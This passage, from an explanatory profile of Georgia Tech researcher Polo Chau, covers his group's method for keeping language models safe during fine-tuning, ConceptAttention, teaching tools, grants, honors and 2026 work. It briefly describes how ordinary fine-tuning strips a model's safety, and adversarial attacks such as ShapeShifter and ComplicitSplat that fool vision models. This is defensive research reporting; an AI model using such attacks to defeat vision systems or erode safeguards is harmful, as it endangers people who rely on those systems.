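The first term trains the model to imitate the text, and the second penalizes it for moving away from the original, safer model. $\lambda$ was 0.5. For a passage with a score of 0.9, imitation has a weight of 0.9 and the penalty 0.05. With a score of 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.45, so the model learns little from the passage and stays close to the original.

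The hardest test used only harmful training data and a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The first two columns of results show the percentage of safe responses to two sets of harmful requests, and the last shows accuracy on a general knowledge test.

| | Safe, first set | Safe, second set | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 75% | 90% | 48% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5% | 3% | 47% |
| Filtering whole examples | 56% | 79% | 47% |
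| Scoring passages | 72% | 89% | 47% |

The new method kept the model nearly as safe as before. It improved on filtering by about 16 and 10 percentage points on the two sets. The researchers reported this as a 20.41% improvement, the average relative gain.

They also proved a limit on how harmful the fine-tuned model can become:

$$\text{Harm}_{\text{new}} \le \text{Harm}_{\text{original}} + \sqrt{2\varepsilon} + \delta$$

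$\varepsilon$ measures how far the new model's responses have moved from the original's, and $\delta$ is the guardrail model's miss rate on the harmful passage it handles worst. If the guardrail always misses even one kind of harmful passage, $\delta$ is 1 and the limit is useless. In practice, the experiments are better evidence than the proof. The method also works only if whoever trains the model chooses to use it, so it doesn't protect against someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it to be harmful.

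### Finding a named concept in an image

Alec Helbling, a doctoral student, led the work on ConceptAttention, which shows where an image-generating model has put a given thing in a picture. In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) studied Flux, a model that turns random noise into a picture that matches a written prompt. Flux divides the picture into patches and represents each patch and each word of the prompt as a list of numbers, called a vector. Its attention layers update each vector using information from the others.

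ConceptAttention adds vectors for any concepts the user names, such as "dragon" or "sky," even if they aren't in the prompt. These vectors go through the same layers as the words of the prompt and use Flux's existing weights, so no extra training is necessary. They take in information from the image patches and from one another but don't affect the patches, so the picture doesn't change.

The software then compares the patches and concepts using the vectors that come out of the attention step:

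$$\phi(o_x, o_c) = \text{softmax}(o_x o_c^{T})$$

The product $o_x o_c^{T}$ gives each patch a score for each concept, and softmax turns each patch's scores into shares that add up to 1. If a patch scored 2 for "cat," 1 for "grass" and 0 for "sky," the shares would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Averaging over several layers and coloring each patch by its share for "cat" produces a heat map of the cat.

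To measure accuracy, Helbling and colleagues used real photos in which people had outlined the objects. They scored each method by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area that either covers. On 4,276 photos that mostly showed one main object, ConceptAttention scored 71.0%, and the best of 11 other methods scored 69.4%. A more common way of reading Flux's attention layers scored 59.9%. The lead was larger on photos that could contain several kinds of object, 51.4% to 38.1%.

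The comparison excluded systems trained on large datasets to outline objects, because Helbling and colleagues wanted to learn what an image generator already represents. For generated pictures, they give only examples as evidence. A heat map shows where Flux represents a dragon but not why the model drew one there. The researchers hoped that people could use the method to understand biases in image generators, which would probably take many maps and some further analysis.

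### His public views on AI

In his 2022 interview with Georgia Tech, Chau described his group's vision as combining "what people and machines do best," and listed "interpretable, fair, safe AI" among its aims. This vision applies the argument of his thesis to a new subject. In 2021, he had given a talk to the American Physical Society titled "Towards Secure and Interpretable AI."

In *Summit*, he and his students argued that interpretability matters most where a model could affect someone's safety, finances or legal status. They wanted developers to be able to check that a network had learned what they thought it had. The tench example is harmless, but a medical model could rely on the wrong part of an image in the same way.

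On its website, the Polo Club of Data Science describes the aim of its safety work as protecting AI from harm and preventing it from doing harm. SHIELD serves the first purpose, and the fine-tuning work serves the second. Chau and his coauthors wrote in *Shield* that their approach was "not a panacea" and recommended using it with other defenses.

Seongmin Lee, another of his doctoral students, led "Interpretation Meets Safety" (2025), a survey of ways to use interpretation to make language models safer. The group calls it the first survey to connect the two fields. The group's own research only partly supports that connection. Summit revealed an unexpected behavior in a classifier but did not correct it, and the new fine-tuning method made a model safer without anyone having to understand the model's internal workings.

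## What has he built at Georgia Tech, and what does he do now?

Chau has spent his whole career as a professor at Georgia Tech. Since August 2026 he has also been associate chair of the School of Computational Science and Engineering, which he joined 14 years earlier. The dates below come from his CV, except the last, which comes from Georgia Tech's *CSE Biweekly Roundup* (2026).

| Post | Dates |
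|---|---|
| Assistant professor | August 2012 to August 2018 |
| Associate professor, with tenure | August 2018 to August 2024 |
| Professor | Since August 2024 |
| Associate director, MS in Analytics | Since 2014 |
| Machine learning area leader, College of Computing | 2018 to 2021 |
| Two industry-relations posts | October 2019 to July 2025 |
| Adjunct associate professor, School of Interactive Computing | Since July 2021 |
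| Associate chair of his school | Since August 2026 |

Chau no longer holds the industry-relations posts at Georgia Tech's data science institute and its machine learning center. In a 2026 article about the new associate chair, Georgia Tech wrote that he had "recently stepped down" from them to make room for his new duties. Polo Club's *Talk Bio* also puts both posts in the past tense. His Georgia Tech profile still lists them as current, but it is out of date.

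As associate chair, Chau helps with faculty development and academic planning, including course schedules, teaching assignments and proposals for new courses. His predecessor, Edmond Chow, held the post for five years, during which the school hired 15 professors and doubled its faculty. Chau told the university that he most looked forward to helping colleagues "build the careers that they want."

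He will also help choose the school's next chair. In *Dean's Dispatch*, the dean of computing, Sarkar (2026), named him to the 12-member search committee. The current chair, Haesun Park, has decided to step down but is staying on during the search.

### The Polo Club of Data Science

Chau's research group, the Polo Club of Data Science, has had that name since at least March 2018, when Georgia Tech used it in an article about his tenure. In late 2025 the group listed 15 members besides Chau: nine doctoral students, two master's students and four undergraduates. Austin Wright had defended his dissertation in April 2025, and doctoral students Seongmin Lee and Ben Hoover defended theirs in 2026.

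The group's stated aim is to build tools that help people understand and work with very large data sets and machine learning models. Besides AI, graphs and security, it works on what it calls social good. Its Firebird project predicted which buildings in Atlanta were at risk of fire, to help the city's fire department decide which to inspect first. Another project lets heart surgeons plan operations in augmented reality, and a third helps investigators look for human trafficking.

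Much of the money comes from US government agencies. These are four of the larger grants on which Chau has been an investigator:

| Funder and subject | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA: protecting object recognition from adversarial examples | 2020–2024 | $1.3 million |
| National Science Foundation (NSF): strengthening machine learning used for security | 2017–2021 | $1.2 million |
| NSF: exploring large graphs | 2016–2020 | $1.2 million |
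| NSF: making large vision models more efficient and easier to use | 2024–2028 | $1.2 million |

The DARPA money funded Georgia Tech's part of a project led by Jason Martin of Intel, within the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program. The group and Intel had already worked together on SHIELD and on ShapeShifter, which used physical objects to fool an object detector. The project began in January 2020, five months after they presented the re-test in which SHIELD failed against informed attackers.

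Several investigators share each NSF grant, so the amounts overstate what Chau's own group received. He led or co-led the first two in the table and is a co-investigator on the newest, which Judy Hoffman leads. Intel also gave $1.5 million for a security research center that Wenke Lee led from 2016 to 2019, with Chau as a co-investigator. Most company contributions are smaller. For example, Google gave $75,000 in September 2025, and the payroll company ADP paid $250,000 for a research project that began in 2022. ADP also adopted the group's LLM Self Defense method to moderate content.

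Chau's CV gives jobs for 11 former doctoral students whom he advised or co-advised. Ten were at companies:

- **Minsuk Kahng**, who led ActiVis, went to Google.
- **Fred Hohman**, who led Summit, went to Apple.
- **Zijie Jay Wang**, who led CNN Explainer, went to OpenAI.

The exception is Shang-Tse Chen, who became an assistant professor at National Taiwan University. Some of these entries may be old, since former students don't always report a new job. Nilaksh Das, who led SHIELD, won the College of Computing's best dissertation award, as did Kahng and Hohman. Hohman and Wang each won the dissertation award of SIGCHI, the main professional society for human-computer interaction.

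Outside Georgia Tech, Chau has helped organize meetings for the two fields he tried to bring together in his thesis. He co-chaired a workshop on interactive data exploration at KDD, a leading data mining conference, from 2013 to 2018, and one on visual explanations of AI at IEEE VIS, the main visualization conference, from 2018 to 2020.

### A class of more than a thousand

Chau has taught Data and Visual Analytics since spring 2013, when it had 35 students. Enrollment reached 273 by fall 2017 and 1,284 in spring 2025, and most of that growth came after the course went online. Georgia Tech first offered it in the online analytics master's program in spring 2018, when enrollment rose only to 287. That fall it opened the course to the much larger online master's program in computer science, and enrollment reached 677, then 1,000 the following spring.

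Georgia Tech calls it the world's largest semester-long university class on the subject and says more than 19,600 students have taken it. The group's enrollment figures add up to 16,725 through spring 2025, so the larger total is plausible for 2026. Mahdi Roozbahani has also been an instructor since fall 2019, and the course relies on a large teaching staff.

Ordinary tasks are difficult in a class this size, and the group has turned some of them into research. Students learn to program interactive charts with D3, a widely used software library. Grading their work by hand would mean opening each chart and trying its controls, so the group built VisGrader, which grades the charts automatically. More than 6,000 students have also used Argo Lite, the group's browser-based tool for drawing and exploring graphs.

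### GAN Lab, CNN Explainer and Transformer Explainer

The group has also built free teaching tools for people outside Georgia Tech. Each runs a small neural network in the web browser, so learners can change something and see the result without installing software or writing code.

Kahng led GAN Lab (2018) with researchers at Google. It teaches generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator makes fake data and a competing network, the discriminator, tries to tell the fakes from real examples. GANs that make images are hard to follow because each image contains thousands of numbers, so GAN Lab uses points on a flat surface. The learner picks or draws a pattern, such as a ring, and starts the training. The fake points gradually move toward the ring, while the background color shows which areas the discriminator classifies as real. Learners can also slow the training down, step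 through it or change the settings, and sometimes they will see it fail.

CNN Explainer (2020) teaches convolutional neural networks, which are widely used to recognize images. A learner chooses a picture, such as a koala or a pizza, and follows it through the layers to the network's prediction. Clicking a unit opens an animation of its calculation, in which a small grid of weights called a filter slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds the results.

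Suppose every row of a 3 × 3 filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1. Over a patch that is dark on the left (0) and bright on the right (1), each row gives 1, so the total is 3. Over a patch that is equally bright everywhere, the positive and negative weights cancel, so the total is 0. This filter therefore responds to vertical edges. Most textbooks give the same arithmetic, but CNN Explainer lets the learner watch the calculation on a real picture and then zoom out to see where the result goes next.

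Transformer Explainer (2024) does the same for the type of network behind chatbots. The learner types the start of a sentence, and GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, predicts the next word or piece of a word. The display shows how much the model draws on each earlier word, and ends with a list of possible next words and their probabilities. A slider controls the "temperature," $T$, which determines how adventurous the model is:

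$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's score for word $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability of choosing it. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1. That chance rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at a temperature of 2. By moving the slider, a beginner can see why the same chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

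Three students, Aeree Cho, Grace Kim and Alexander Karpekov, led the work on Transformer Explainer. Chau told Georgia Tech (2026) that it had reached "over half a million learners worldwide." According to his CV, courses at MIT, Columbia and the University of Toronto have used it.

These numbers show that people want such tools, but they don't measure how much people learn from them. Kahng and Chau studied this for GAN Lab in *How Does Visualization Help People Learn Deep Learning?* (2020) by observing people using it and analyzing its usage logs. In a small study by the CNN Explainer team, students said the tool made the networks easier to understand and was enjoyable to use. Neither kind of study can show that people learn more from these tools than from a good lecture or video, which would take a comparison group and a test afterward.

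### Honors

Chau's personal awards have come mostly from Georgia Tech and companies. The College of Computing gave him its research awards for junior faculty in 2015 and for mid-career faculty in 2022. He received a Google Faculty Research Award in 2015 and Intel's Outstanding Researcher Award in 2019. Georgia Tech honored him as a mentor of undergraduate researchers in 2023, and in 2024 he received an Innovator Award for his work on the analytics master's program. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, has included him in its Distinguished Speaker program since 2020.

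He shared two other honors with larger groups. In 2025 he was on a team that received the Dean's Award for Faculty for establishing Georgia Tech's leadership in AI. In 2026 the analytics program won the UPS George D. Smith Prize. INFORMS, a professional society for operations research and analytics, gives the prize for preparing students to work in the field.

Chau's biography also lists 19 "best paper/poster/demo type awards," which he shares with students and other coauthors. His CV shows only nine outright wins since 2012, so the total must include honorable mentions and runner-up places. Five of the nine were for posters and three were at workshops. The other was a best student paper award at a 2014 data mining conference, for research on fake Yelp reviews. Some of the runner-up places were at more prominent conferences, including one for Firebird at KDD in 2016. ConceptAttention won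 one of the workshop prizes in 2025, and the organizers of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, chose it for a talk, as they did with about 1% of submissions.

### His work in 2026

Chau is on the 2025–2026 external scientific advisory board of the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research project that lets scientists study and alter the internal workings of large open AI models over the internet. Few university groups can afford the computers needed to run such models, so a shared service could let many more researchers do this kind of interpretability work.

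His CV lists a talk at Stanford on January 16, 2026, "Visual and Algorithmic Interpretation for Responsible AI." On June 4 he gave a keynote in Denver at a workshop of CVPR, a major computer vision conference. According to an earlier issue of Georgia Tech's *CSE Biweekly Roundup* (2026), he spoke about using realistic simulations to find physical situations in which vision models fail. His students Mansi Phute and Matthew Hull led that research. One of their attacks, ComplicitSplat, hides camouflage in a 3D scene so that it appears only from certain viewpoints.

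The group also continues to work on the safety of language models. ShengYun Peng, who led the safety basin research, worked with Meta on RECAP, a training method that teaches a model to abandon a flawed line of reasoning and return to a safe and helpful answer. Aeree Cho's latest project, UNIPO, is an interactive display that shows how reinforcement learning (training by reward) changes a language model one token at a time. It received an honorable mention for best short paper at the 2026 IEEE VIS conference.

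A newer subject is associative memory, in which a network recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it. Hoover wrote his dissertation on it. In June 2026 NVIDIA awarded Chau four workstation graphics cards and two small robotics computers to develop an associative memory model for robots. The group also has three papers at the December 2026 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Two are about flow models, a family that includes many image generators, and the third presents a test of how well AI systems reason about space in 3D environments.
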